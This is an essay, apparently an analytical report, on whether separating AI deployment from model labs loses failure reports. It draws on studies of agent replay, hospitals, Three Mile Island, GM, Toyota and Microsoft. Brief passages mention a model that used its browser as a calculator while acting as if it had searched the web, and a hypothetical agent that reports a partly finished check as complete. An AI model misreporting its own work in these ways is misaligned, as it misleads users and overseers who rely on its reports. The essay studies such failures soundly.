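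*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recording a failed run helps to reproduce the failure, using 536 failed runs in which teams of AI agents had attempted tasks on the web. Starting a task again reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure and letting the agents continue from there raised this to 81%. The failure recurred in all three of three attempts in 41% of cases without the recording and 52% with it. The advantage was greatest when the agents could reuse at least nine recorded steps, so recordings may help with the long tasks that businesses give to agents.

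A designer with a good log can therefore reproduce many failures without travelling, though it may take several attempts. Confirming that a repair has worked is harder. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 tasks that the agents had originally completed, and more than half of the reruns failed. If a lab replays the bank's case on a new model and sees the correct refusal once, that refusal may have happened by chance.

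Designers can also use past records to find some failures that no customer has reported, without any contact with the people who use the model. Direct evidence for this comes from an AI lab, OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the beginnings of past conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the rate of a misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. It would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

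### What the log leaves out

The OpenAI study covered ordinary chat much better than business use. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the interface that businesses use to build their own systems. Its largest error was for the calculator fault in GPT-5.4, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay and the real environment. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. The robot arm's designers had the same problem when they tested the arm with tape instead of solder.

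Rebuilding the environment is especially hard for agents because they read files, query databases and change their contents. Williams and colleagues tried it with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, using a second model to simulate the agent's tool responses. They asked another model to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. With little context, the simulation passed as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

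So a lab can rebuild a complicated environment if it has access to the parts. OpenAI had access because the sessions were its own. To rebuild the bank agent's environment, it would need the client records as they stood on the day of the failure and some access to the bank's systems. Contracts and privacy rules may prevent the lab from getting even the log.

Without those surroundings, a replay can appear accurate when it is not. Chawla and Koul warn that their method is reliable only if a step depends entirely on its recorded input, which is not true of a step that reads a clock or a database. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested this by rerunning the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results.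 When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

Most of the 26 additional matches had differed only in details of the printed text, such as when a login expired. But in four, the printed output and test results had matched under the first settings while the phone app's database contained different records, which an engineer who compared only the transcripts would have missed. Liu and Lu did not establish whether the differences would affect a repair.

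At the bank, the log might show that the agent searched the ownership register for a company's owners and found one name. A replay would return the same name and the model would approve the client again, so the designers could reasonably conclude that the agent had done nothing wrong. An engineer on site might discover that the agent lacked permission to see confidential owners, or that staff usually added a spouse's documents the day after opening the file. The bank's specialists might never mention this habit, just as the factory's staff never mentioned the yellow boards.

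A single log also contains only one case. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to their corrected code to see whether their tests would detect them. Of these, 110 made no difference on the inputs in the six recordings, so no test based on those recordings could have detected them. Similarly, a lab that receives a log of one wrong approval learns little about the other kinds of ownership the bank deals with.

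An error may also leave no sign in the log. Von Hippel and Tyre found that using the machines in the factory was valuable because it produced obvious symptoms, such as a machine that stopped or misplaced a part. A wrong approval looks like a correct one until somebody who knows the client notices the error. In this respect, AI designers may depend on people in the field even more than the designers of the factory machines did.

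Users' habits have already caused this kind of trouble for an AI lab. In March 2026, people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to report that it was performing worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its employees' use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. One of the three causes was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, helped hide the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible, and it plans to have more employees use the exact public version.

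These faults were in the software and settings around the model, and the delay occurred without any corporate split. Anthropic's engineers did not have to visit users, who could describe the problem well enough from a distance, partly because thousands of them used the same product and could compare their experiences in public. A bank's private agent has no such community, so the lab would depend on the bank's staff and the engineer on site to work out which circumstances to report. When they cannot tell, a designer may still have to visit the bank, or the engineer may have to spend time at the lab.

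## How do reports of failure get lost on the way to designers?

A designer can only decide to visit the bank after hearing that something went wrong there. Whether the designer hears depends on the person who first saw the failure and on everyone who handled the report afterwards. The best evidence of where such reports stop comes from a study of hospital nurses, an inquiry into a nuclear accident and investigations of two car makers. None of this evidence comes from AI labs. Most of it concerns people who worked for the same organization, so it also suggests how much gets lost without a corporate split.

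### Workarounds that leave no report

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses in nine hospitals. Eight of the nine had reputations for excellent nursing, so poor management is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she did not need. The other 166 were what they call problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, late, broken or wrong.

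In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what she needed to do to keep caring for the patient, told nobody, and did not look into the cause. One night nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and the people who supplied it had no reason to change anything. In the other 7%, about a dozen cases, the nurse told somebody what had happened. Tucker and Edmondson counted these generously, including cases where the nurse made only a single phone call to the department responsible.

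The nurses were not careless. Nine out of ten of those the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Failures took up about 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift, which left little time to trace causes. Most of the nurses interviewed took pride in working around obstacles, and 70% thought their manager expected them to cope alone. One said her manager would respond to a small problem with "Solve it yourself." When nurses needed help, they usually asked someone they knew well instead of the person best placed to correct the fault.

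A forward deployed engineer works under similar conditions. The customer is present, the schedule is tight, and engineers are considered good if they get the system running without bothering anybody. The extra rule at the bank might take an afternoon to write, and the engineer would have good reason to be pleased with it.

The 93% figure should not be applied directly to AI. Most of the nurses' problems were minor, and Tucker and Edmondson give no equivalent figure for the 28 errors, which were closer to safety failures. Engineers' workarounds also leave more of a record than nurses' do. A rule added to work around a model's failure appears in the code and probably in a change record, so a lab could find many workarounds later if the customer allowed it and someone checked those records for signs of model failures.

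Even a problem that is reported may not get fixed. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a related paper by Tucker and colleagues in which nurses again passed on 7% of problems, and the hospital changed its system in only one instance. The two papers come from the same research programme, so the second adds detail more than independent support. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes but had given up because nobody seemed to listen. An engineer who hears nothing back from a lab may also stop reporting problems.

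The nurses and the departments that supplied them belonged to the same hospitals, so problems went unreported even without a split between companies. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". A lab that employs all its deployment engineers should therefore still expect many workarounds to go unreported.

Internal boundaries did contribute, however. In 91% of the problems, information or material had failed to reach the nurse properly, often from another department. Tucker and Edmondson also observed that managers were more likely to hear of problems when they were present on the unit. If a split means nobody from the lab is around when engineers talk about their week, the lab loses one of the few conditions that helped get nurses' problems reported. If engineers already report only a small share of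 the problems they patch, losing those reports would deprive the designers of nearly everything they learn this way.

### A warning that nobody owned

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had noticed a dangerous failure, written it down and worked out how to respond before the reactor's core partly melted on March 28, 1979. In that accident, a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that an incident 18 months earlier had foreshadowed the accident.

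In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, because a rising water level in one part of the system suggested that the whole system had too much. The core was undamaged because the reactor was running at low power and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

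Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote a memo that November proposing that the company tell customers when to leave the cooling water running. A colleague in customer service replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he proposed a specific instruction for operators.

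Customer service would have had to send out that instruction, and its staff reasonably worried that operators who left the water running might fill the system completely and damage the equipment. In August 1978 a customer-service manager wrote to the engineering side to ask about this. Nobody had settled the question when the accident happened seven months later, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the instruction.

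Engineering at Babcock & Wilcox had written the warning, and customer service had raised a technical objection and asked the right people about it. Both had acted defensibly, but each could assume the other would act next, and no one person was responsible for getting an answer by a certain date.

The warning was going from designers to the field and the bank engineer's report was going the other way, but the handover could fail in the same way in either direction. A lab might find that its model overlooks co-owners and ask its deployment company to tell every bank. If the deployment company then asked whether the proposed fix would block too many honest clients, the warning could wait for months while each side believed the other was handling it.

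A legal duty to report defects did not prevent the loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* describes a month-long investigation in the autumn of 1979 into whether Babcock & Wilcox had broken a federal rule on reporting them. In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (Denton, 1980), a senior official at the commission was still answering questions about press reports that the company's own analyses contained information its customers had needed sooner.

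Engineering and customer service belonged to the same company, so separate ownership cannot explain what happened to Dunn's warning. But the division between departments contributed, because neither could issue the instruction on its own judgement. In a single unit, the same experts might still have disagreed about overfilling the system, but one manager would have been responsible for the question and had the authority to answer it. A rule that assigned each safety question to someone and set a deadline would probably have worked about as well, without reorganization.

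Evidence on operator training from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island bears more directly on a corporate split. The commission called training the clearest example of the shortcomings of divided responsibility. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, was legally responsible for training but lacked the expertise, so it hired Babcock & Wilcox to provide parts of the programme. Babcock & Wilcox was responsible only for the parts in its contract, and its instructors did not know the exact procedures in force at the plant. The contract defined where each company's duty ended, but nobody was responsible for whether the whole programme prepared the operators for an accident.

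The commission also described "a serious lack of communication" on critical safety matters, both within and among the companies involved. It did not try to measure whether poor communication within companies or among them did more harm, and the two effects cannot be separated in this accident.

### A safety fault with the wrong label

Engineers at General Motors (GM) described part of a fault accurately but missed the part that killed people. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily, so a knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate if the car crashed.

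GM knew about the stalling by 2004, when a Cobalt stalled on its test track after the driver's knee brushed the key fob (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). Its engineers reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car, so they treated the fault as a matter of customer convenience. The engineers who studied the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags, according to Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM's board hired to investigate. He told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that this misunderstanding led GM's committees to debate whether each possible fix was worth its cost.

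A series of cheap remedies followed. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a February 2005 notice telling dealers, but not car owners, that the car could stall and suggesting that customers take unessential items off their key chains. The next month, engineers gave a committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also planned to change the slot in the key to a hole, which would have made the key harder to turn by accident, but a dispute with the supplier delayed the change until 2009. GM might have settled the dispute much sooner if it had thought lives depended on it.

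Other GM staff were meanwhile looking at the airbags. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, contains Valukas's account of how that work stalled. In March 2007, officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked GM about Cobalts whose airbags had failed to open. GM's product investigators, whose job was to find the causes of faults, decided not to pursue the matter. A group that assessed crashes for the legal department took it over, and an engineer there kept a chart of the cases. GM did little else about them until 2009.

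*GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a summary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Valukas's finding that nobody had told the engineer with the chart what to produce or by when. His work became harder because the engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version in 2006 without giving it a new part number, and later denied changing it. GM's investigators could not see why newer cars had far fewer of these crashes.

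In 2013, an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt finally took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. GM began its recall in February 2014. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015), citing Reuters, linked the defect to 124 deaths.

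Reports of the wrong approvals at the bank could get lost in a similar way. Suppose the deployment company files them under "customer data quality" because the ownership register is untidy, while a safety team at the lab is studying why the same model sometimes reports a partly finished check as complete. Each group would have half of the explanation, but the label would give neither a reason to contact the other.

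A defect can also be missed when reports of it are filed under different categories. At the House hearing, Representative Paul Tonko pointed out that car makers sent NHTSA their early-warning reports under 23 broad categories, and that the Cobalt's defect fell into several of them, including engine, airbags and "other". The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) adds that the system had no code for ignition switches. GM recorded the component in one fatal crash as "Unknown" and in another as "Engine and Engine Cooling". The Center, a consumer group, counted 2,004 death or injury claims involving the recalled models. That total covers every cause, so many of the claims probably had nothing to do with the switch, but an analyst would have had to search across the codes to find the pattern.

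### Mistake or motive?

The Center for Auto Safety does not accept that GM's label was an honest mistake. It called Valukas's report "an elaborate whitewash" and noted that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over whether a loss of engine power was a safety defect. At the hearing, Representative Diana DeGette said that GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles for stalling in June 2004, while its engineers were treating the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience. In October 2005, a GM employee whose Chevrolet Impala had stalled at 45 miles per hour wrote to colleagues that she was "thinking big recall", but GM did not recall that model until nearly nine years later.

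These facts make it hard to believe that nobody at GM understood the danger of a stall. They fit less well with a plan to hide the airbag problem from the start, because no evidence shows that the engineers who handled the stalls in 2005 knew the airbags were involved. Valukas says he found nobody who recognized information about the Cobalt as a safety matter and deliberately withheld it.

GM's rules nevertheless gave people reasons not to change the label. According to passages that Aerossurance quotes, staff who proposed a change affecting several models became responsible for its cost in all of them. Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A deployment company could unintentionally create similar pressures, for example if an engineer who reports a model fault must investigate it in unpaid hours, or if the customer's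 lawyers read every report before it leaves the bank.

*General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* (2015) records the company's admission that it failed to disclose the defect to the regulator and the public from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014. Lost reports therefore do not explain this last part of the delay. Improving the feedback path does not help much if people who have the information choose not to disclose it.

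GM was one company throughout, and it had a committee designed to catch this kind of mistake. Valukas explains that the committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that someone would recognize when a fault in one system affected another. The committee still missed the connection between the key and the airbags, even though the right specialists could have been present. A single unit might well have made the same error in 2005.

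The division of work did more damage after 2007, when the airbag cases went to people whose job was to assess legal claims. Even then, better procedures could have made up for it. Valukas found that GM's staff failed to use information in the company's own databases that linked the airbags to the switch. On balance, the case is stronger evidence against weak procedures than against separation. It also suggests that keeping everyone in one company is not enough to ensure that reports reach designers.

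### Distrust of outsiders

A Wisconsin state trooper linked unopened airbags to GM's ignition switch years before the company did, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says*. The trooper was investigating a crash that killed two teenage girls. The trooper's report reached NHTSA in 2007, but the regulator did not order a recall investigation. A copy was also in GM's legal files for about six years. Representative Morgan Griffith said at the House hearing that only one person, a legal assistant, had opened the file in that time.

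A company can receive an outsider's report and give it too little weight. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because some had accelerated without the driver intending it. In the 2011 report *A Road Forward*, a panel appointed by Toyota and led by the former US transport secretary Rodney Slater concluded that the company had been sceptical and defensive towards complaints from customers, regulators and other outsiders. Yet Toyota was famous for how it treated problems that its own workers raised. Any assembly-line worker could stop the line over a defect, and managers were supposed to welcome the interruption.

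The panel also criticized the distance between Toyota's American operations and its decision-makers. The company's North American sales, manufacturing and engineering arms reported separately to headquarters in Japan, which decided on recalls. Information could also be slow to pass between regions. In September 2009 Toyota sent distributors in Europe and Canada repair instructions for sticking accelerator pedals, but it did not recall American cars for the same fault until January 2010.

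Some of Toyota's scepticism was justified. Many critics blamed the cars' electronics, but NASA engineers, after a long investigation for the US government, found no electronic fault that explained the reports. Designers who treat every complaint as proof of a defect will waste a lot of time, so somebody has to filter the complaints. But whoever does this may judge a complaint more by who sent it than by its content.

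AI designers can dismiss a report especially easily because an agent's behaviour depends on the customer's instructions, records and software as well as on the model, so they can always plausibly blame the customer's side. The designer of the robot arm also blamed its users, telling them that they were programming it incorrectly, even though they worked for the same company as he did. A researcher might be more willing to believe a deployment engineer who is a colleague down the corridor than one who works for a separate company and was trained by a consultancy.

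Toyota's case comes closest of these to showing an effect of separation itself, because the same company apparently handled reports from inside and outside differently. But the reports also differed in quality: a worker who stops the line can point to the faulty part, while a driver whose car surged once on a motorway may have nothing to show. We therefore can't tell from the panel's findings how much of the difference in handling came from distrust and how much from better evidence. Toyota also owned its operations in both North America and Japan, so the distance between them was not a matter of ownership.

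### How small losses add up

Even if everyone is fairly conscientious, a path with several steps can lose enough reports to hide a pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 customers each run 5,000 tasks on the same model, and that a particular failure occurs once in 50,000 tasks. Those million tasks would produce 20 failures on average.

Each of the 200 customers can expect an average of 0.1 failures, so about 19 will see the failure, and only about one will see it twice. Nearly all who see it will take it for a single odd event, which a sensible engineer might patch and forget. Only someone who receives reports from many customers can see that these events are the same failure.

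Now suppose an engineer has to notice a failure, record it and send the report to a manager, who has to forward it to the designers. If 80% get through each of these four steps, the designers can expect about eight reports (20 × 0.8⁴ = 8.2). If a split adds another handover, and the people there forward half of what they receive, the designers can expect about four.

Suppose also that the designers have many other things to do and investigate a failure only after five reports of it. The number that actually arrive will vary by chance around the expected number, λ. If the failures are independent of each other and each report gets through or fails independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of at least five reports is then:

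P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

With four steps, the chance of an investigation is about 91%. The extra handover halves the number of reports, but it cuts the chance of an investigation by more than half, to about 39%, because the expected number of reports falls below the designers' threshold.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how the other mechanisms compare:

| What happens to the reports | Reports expected | Chance that designers investigate |
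|---|---|---|
| Four steps, each passing 80% | 8.2 | 91% |
| The same, with a further handover that passes half | 4.1 | 39% |
| Four steps, but staff file the reports evenly under two labels and nobody combines them | 4.1 under each label | 63% |
| Engineers pass on 7% of failures, as the nurses did, and the other three steps pass 80% | 0.7 | Under 0.1% |

All of these inputs are invented except the 7%, which comes from a very different workplace. Still, the last row suggests that the largest loss could happen before reports reach a boundary between companies. If engineers behave anything like the nurses, almost every report disappears by then, and removing the boundary would do little good.

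An extra handover would do less harm than the table suggests if the people handling it combined matching reports and explained them well. An experienced group that did this might persuade the designers to investigate after three reports instead of five. The chance of an investigation would then rise from 39% to about 78%, even though the group still passed on only half of the reports it received.

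In this model, if the designers keep old reports, the chance returns to 91% once customers have run twice as many tasks. The handover therefore mostly delays the investigation, but by then the failure will have happened about 40 times instead of 20.

The weakest assumption is probably that each report gets through independently of the others. At GM, a single label affected every report about stalling, and in 2007 the airbag cases all went to the wrong group. Suppose the extra handover is equally likely to pass all reports of this type or reject them all. The chance of an investigation is then about 46%, slightly better than before, but it can never rise above 50%, however many more failures occur. A consistent misunderstanding at one handover could therefore be worse in the long run than random losses at several.

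Reports of serious failures may be more likely to reach designers. If designers investigate after a single report, the extra handover makes little difference, because the chance that at least one report arrives is still about 98%. People are also more likely to pass on a serious failure at each step. The customer complains loudly, a contract or law may require notice, and managers make time for it. The nurse whose manager ignored small problems said that managers did pay attention to problems she could not solve herself.

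A serious event can bring in lawyers, as the Cobalt crashes did, and the file may then go to people who assess claims instead of people who can change the product. Details can also get lost as a case moves up to executives. When a committee of GM executives considered a recall in December 2013, the staff who presented the case did not mention the deaths, according to Aerossurance's quotations from Valukas. The committee saw no urgency, and GM took about six more weeks to begin the recall.

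People often learn only later how serious a failure was. The Davis-Besse incident caused no damage largely because the reactor happened to be at low power. If the client the bank's agent wrongly approved happens to be honest, that failure will look minor too, and the engineer will have little reason to report it.

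## What do studies that measure structure and quality find?

That calculation used invented loss rates, but some companies keep real records detailed enough to test a related question, whether a product does worse when its makers work in separate groups. Researchers have studied such records from Microsoft, a large carmaker and a group of pizza stores, but apparently not from an AI lab.

### Who edited Windows Vista

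*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether Microsoft's organization chart could predict which Windows Vista binaries (the separate files of machine code that make up the system) would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. Several thousand engineers worked on Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries.

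They calculated eight measures for each binary from Microsoft's staff records and edit log. Three are counts: the engineers who had edited the binary, those who had edited it and then left the company, and the edits. The other five describe where in the company the edits came from.

Nagappan and colleagues illustrate these measures with an invented company of 100 people in three divisions, where 32 engineers made 250 edits to one file. One manager's small group made 190 of the edits, or 76%, which makes that group the file's owner. If no small group had passed 75%, ownership would have gone to a more senior manager further from the code, which the researchers expected to be a bad sign. Another measure counts the divisions that made more than 10% of the edits each. The three divisions made 200, 40 and 10 edits, so the count is two. A lower count should be better.

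The researchers combined the eight measures in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(failure-prone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a₁x₁ + … + a₈x₈))

Each x is one of the measures, and the constant c and the weights a are the values that best fit the data. They fitted the model to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, flagging a binary as failure-prone if its predicted probability was above 0.5. They did this for 50 random splits. For comparison, they also built five models from features of the code and its testing, which engineers had traditionally used for such predictions. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

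| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| How much engineers had changed the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model had the highest precision and recall, even though it uses no information about what the code does. Test coverage was almost as precise but missed nearly half of the failure-prone binaries.

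This result is strong evidence about prediction but much weaker evidence about cause. A difficult piece of software attracts engineers from all over a company, and it might have failed just as often if one team had written all of it. In addition, three of the eight measures count people and edits, which have little to do with structure. A statistical check kept all eight in the model, so each seems to improve the predictions, but the paper doesn't report how well the five structural measures predict failures on their own.

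The study also covers only one product. Wilson (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, reviews later research that found links between failures and code ownership in both Vista and its successor, Windows 7. The measures of ownership included the number of engineers with little experience of a component and the share of the work done by its main owner. The links are therefore less likely to be an accident of one release, though both products came from the same company.

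### The same system, built in many places

Bird and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, used the same product and the same six months of failures, but sorted the binaries by where their engineers worked. Microsoft's Vista developers worked in 59 buildings on 21 campuses in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers assigned a binary to a building if engineers there made at least 75% of its edits. Otherwise, they tried the group of buildings that shared a cafeteria, then the campus, and so on up to the whole world.

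In their main comparison, binaries developed by engineers in widely separated places had 9.2% more failures than the others. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of developers. They then compared binaries at each level of distance with those developed in a single building, and the largest statistically significant increase in failures was 6%. Failures did not consistently increase with distance, since this 6% was for engineers on different campuses in the same region, and the difference for engineers on different continents was not significant. The distant binaries were about as complex as the rest and had similar dependencies and test coverage, so managers had not reserved the harder work for engineers who worked near each other.

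Bird and colleagues reconcile this result with that of Nagappan and colleagues by distinguishing an engineer's location from their place on the organization chart. Engineers in Redmond, near Seattle, and in Hyderabad, India, could have the same direct manager, so a binary written half in each city might still belong to one small group. Two engineers on the same corridor could belong to divisions whose reporting lines met only near the top of the company. Bird and colleagues conclude that organizational differences are much stronger indicators of quality than geography.

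Headcount may also account for some of the contrast. When Bird and colleagues added the number of developers to their model, it explained 33% of the variation in failures, up from 2–4%. The earlier study included headcount among its organizational measures, which would have helped those measures predict failures, while the later one controlled for headcount before judging the effect of distance. If both had treated headcount the same way, organization and geography might have looked less different.

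Microsoft also worked hard to prevent distance from causing problems. In the early phases, experienced staff moved from Redmond to Hyderabad. Many were originally from India and already had the trust of the engineers in Redmond. The sites held daily calls and took turns meeting at inconvenient hours. Everyone used the same tools, and one engineer was responsible for each piece of code from design to maintenance. These practices might explain the good result, but Bird and colleagues did not test them.

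An AI lab could borrow most of these practices for a deployment company, but it would have more trouble recreating the relationship between the sites. They had worked together for years, with equivalent pay and no threat that one would close if another did better. Bird and colleagues say they have no reason to expect the same result from outsourced work. DeployCo falls between in-house and outsourced work, since OpenAI owns most of it but many of its engineers came from a consultancy.

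A more basic limit of both Vista studies is that they measure how the people who wrote the product were organized, and moving deployment to another company doesn't reorganize the people who train the model. So the studies bear most directly on what the two companies build together, such as a customer's agent. They give little reason to expect a worse model, except because its designers no longer receive reports from deployment.

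### Gaps in coordination at a carmaker

Formal structure matters less if people talk to each other anyway. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) tried to measure this communication at a major car company. They mapped the vehicle as a network of subsystems, such as the front suspension and the steering wheel, with a strong link between two subsystems if the design of each depends heavily on the other. They mapped the engineers' communication about those subsystems as a second network. If the link between two subsystems was stronger than the link between their engineers, the difference was a "coordination deficit".

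According to Reliable Plant, a trade publication, Hopp first considered a survey to find out who had talked to whom, but the design work had begun up to five years earlier and many of the engineers had moved on. The company refused access to emails and phone records because it found that too intrusive. The researchers instead used engineering change orders, the forms that record nearly every step in the design of a part and the engineers involved.

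Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs in both the 2005 and 2006 model years. In the 2006 data, which had 3,159 observations, an increase of one standard deviation in the deficit (0.068) went with about 0.17 more warranty incidents, on a measure that averaged 4.54. That is an increase of roughly 4%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 6%. The model predicts about 0.7 more incidents at the largest deficit than at the smallest, or 16% of the average.

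These estimates control for the subsystem's earlier warranty record, its number of parts, the share of new parts, several features of the design process and the number of engineers. Subsystems with more engineers had slightly fewer warranty incidents, although the evidence for this is weak. This differs from the Vista result, so adding people to a component does not seem to harm it in every case.

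Hopp told Reliable Plant that about 20% of design problems could be traced to inadequate communication, roughly as many as came from engineers' individual mistakes. Managers in the industry had told him that about 40% of quality problems start in design and the rest in manufacturing. If both figures are right, poor communication accounts for about 8% of all quality problems. That would be well worth fixing, but it is far from the main cause of quality problems in cars.

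When the researchers ranked subsystems from least to most strongly connected to the rest of the vehicle, warranty claims rose until about the seventh decile and then fell, so the most complex subsystems did not have the most repairs. Hopp's explanation is that everybody knows the most complex subsystems will be difficult and gives them attention, simple ones need little coordination, and those in between get overlooked.

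AI deployment could produce a similar gap. OpenAI's in-house engineers take on new and unusual projects, where people expect problems and researchers are likely to be interested. A tool that summarizes meeting notes needs little contact with research. The bank's agent for client checks may look routine once many banks have ordered one, but it still depends heavily on how the model reads an ownership register.

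The deficit is a useful measure for this subject because it depends on contact between people, regardless of who employs them. A single company whose teams never spoke would have a larger deficit than a separate deployment company whose engineers regularly reached the right researchers. But change orders record only the communication that went through the system, so two engineers who settled a problem over lunch would appear not to have coordinated.

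Gokpinar and colleagues checked whether a hidden factor was distorting their result and found no sign of one. The 2006 figures are still open to doubt, because subsystems with many connections also tended to have larger deficits (the correlation was 0.52), and the estimate of the deficit's effect did not account for the number or strength of those connections. Some of the extra repairs may therefore have come from the complexity of the subsystem rather than from poor communication among its engineers.

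The same researchers later reached a different conclusion from Bird and colleagues about distance. *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) examined four of the carmaker's vehicle programmes and found that splitting a subsystem's design across sites around the world made tasks more likely to finish late and led to more design errors. The effect on errors was greater for subsystems with many connections. Cars have physical parts that must fit together, which may make distance more harmful than it is in software. The measures also differed. Bird and colleagues counted failures after release, while the carmaker study counted change orders that an engineer had marked as a design error, choosing from a list of about 40 reasons. Such labels can be wrong in consistent ways, as GM's experience with the ignition switch suggests.

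### Pizza stores with different owners

All of the engineers in these studies worked inside one company. The closest evidence on ownership itself comes from Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, which followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners.

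The study used weekly figures to track unit costs, which fell significantly as stores gained experience. A store's costs also fell as other stores with the same owner gained experience, so those stores were apparently learning from one another. Experience at stores with different owners had no detectable effect, even though all the stores shared a brand and were in the same corner of one state.

The study covered only 36 stores, so its failure to detect an effect does not prove that nothing was passed on. Owners may also prefer to keep cost savings to themselves, because a cheaper way to run a store gives them an advantage over nearby franchises. They would have less reason to keep quiet about a safety problem, such as an oven that could catch fire.

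The result's implications for a majority-owned subsidiary depend on why common ownership helped. If stores shared lessons because one person profited from all of them, DeployCo resembles a store with the same owner, since OpenAI has the majority stake and gains when either company does better. If they shared lessons because the same manager visited each store every week, or because staff covered shifts at more than one, the stake matters little. DeployCo has its own management, so lessons would pass between it and OpenAI mainly through the engineers OpenAI has lent it. Anthropic has not disclosed its stake in Ode, which makes the comparison with common ownership harder if shared profit was the reason. Its plan to place its own engineers in Ode's projects looks more promising if lessons spread through shared managers or staff.

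The comparison is also imperfect because the lessons passed between stores that did the same job, while a safety report has to get from the field to the designers. The study is more relevant to how lessons spread among customers. It suggests that a workaround could spread among DeployCo's customers without reaching those of an independent consultancy that uses the same model.

In principle, the franchisor could have carried lessons between owners, as a lab could between its deployment partners. According to *Franchising, ownership, and experience* (Kalnins and Mayer, 2004), franchisors usually write down what they learn, so those lessons should help stores both near and far, while much of what an owner learns stays unwritten and is useful mainly nearby. But in Pennsylvania, what the corporation wrote down was apparently not enough to spread cost savings from one owner's stores to another's.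 A lab that wants to do better would probably have to collect lessons deliberately, since a shared brand or model does not spread them automatically.

Darr and colleagues also found that the stores quickly lost what they had learned. If deployment engineers forget as fast, reports held until a quarterly meeting will contain fewer of the details a designer needs.

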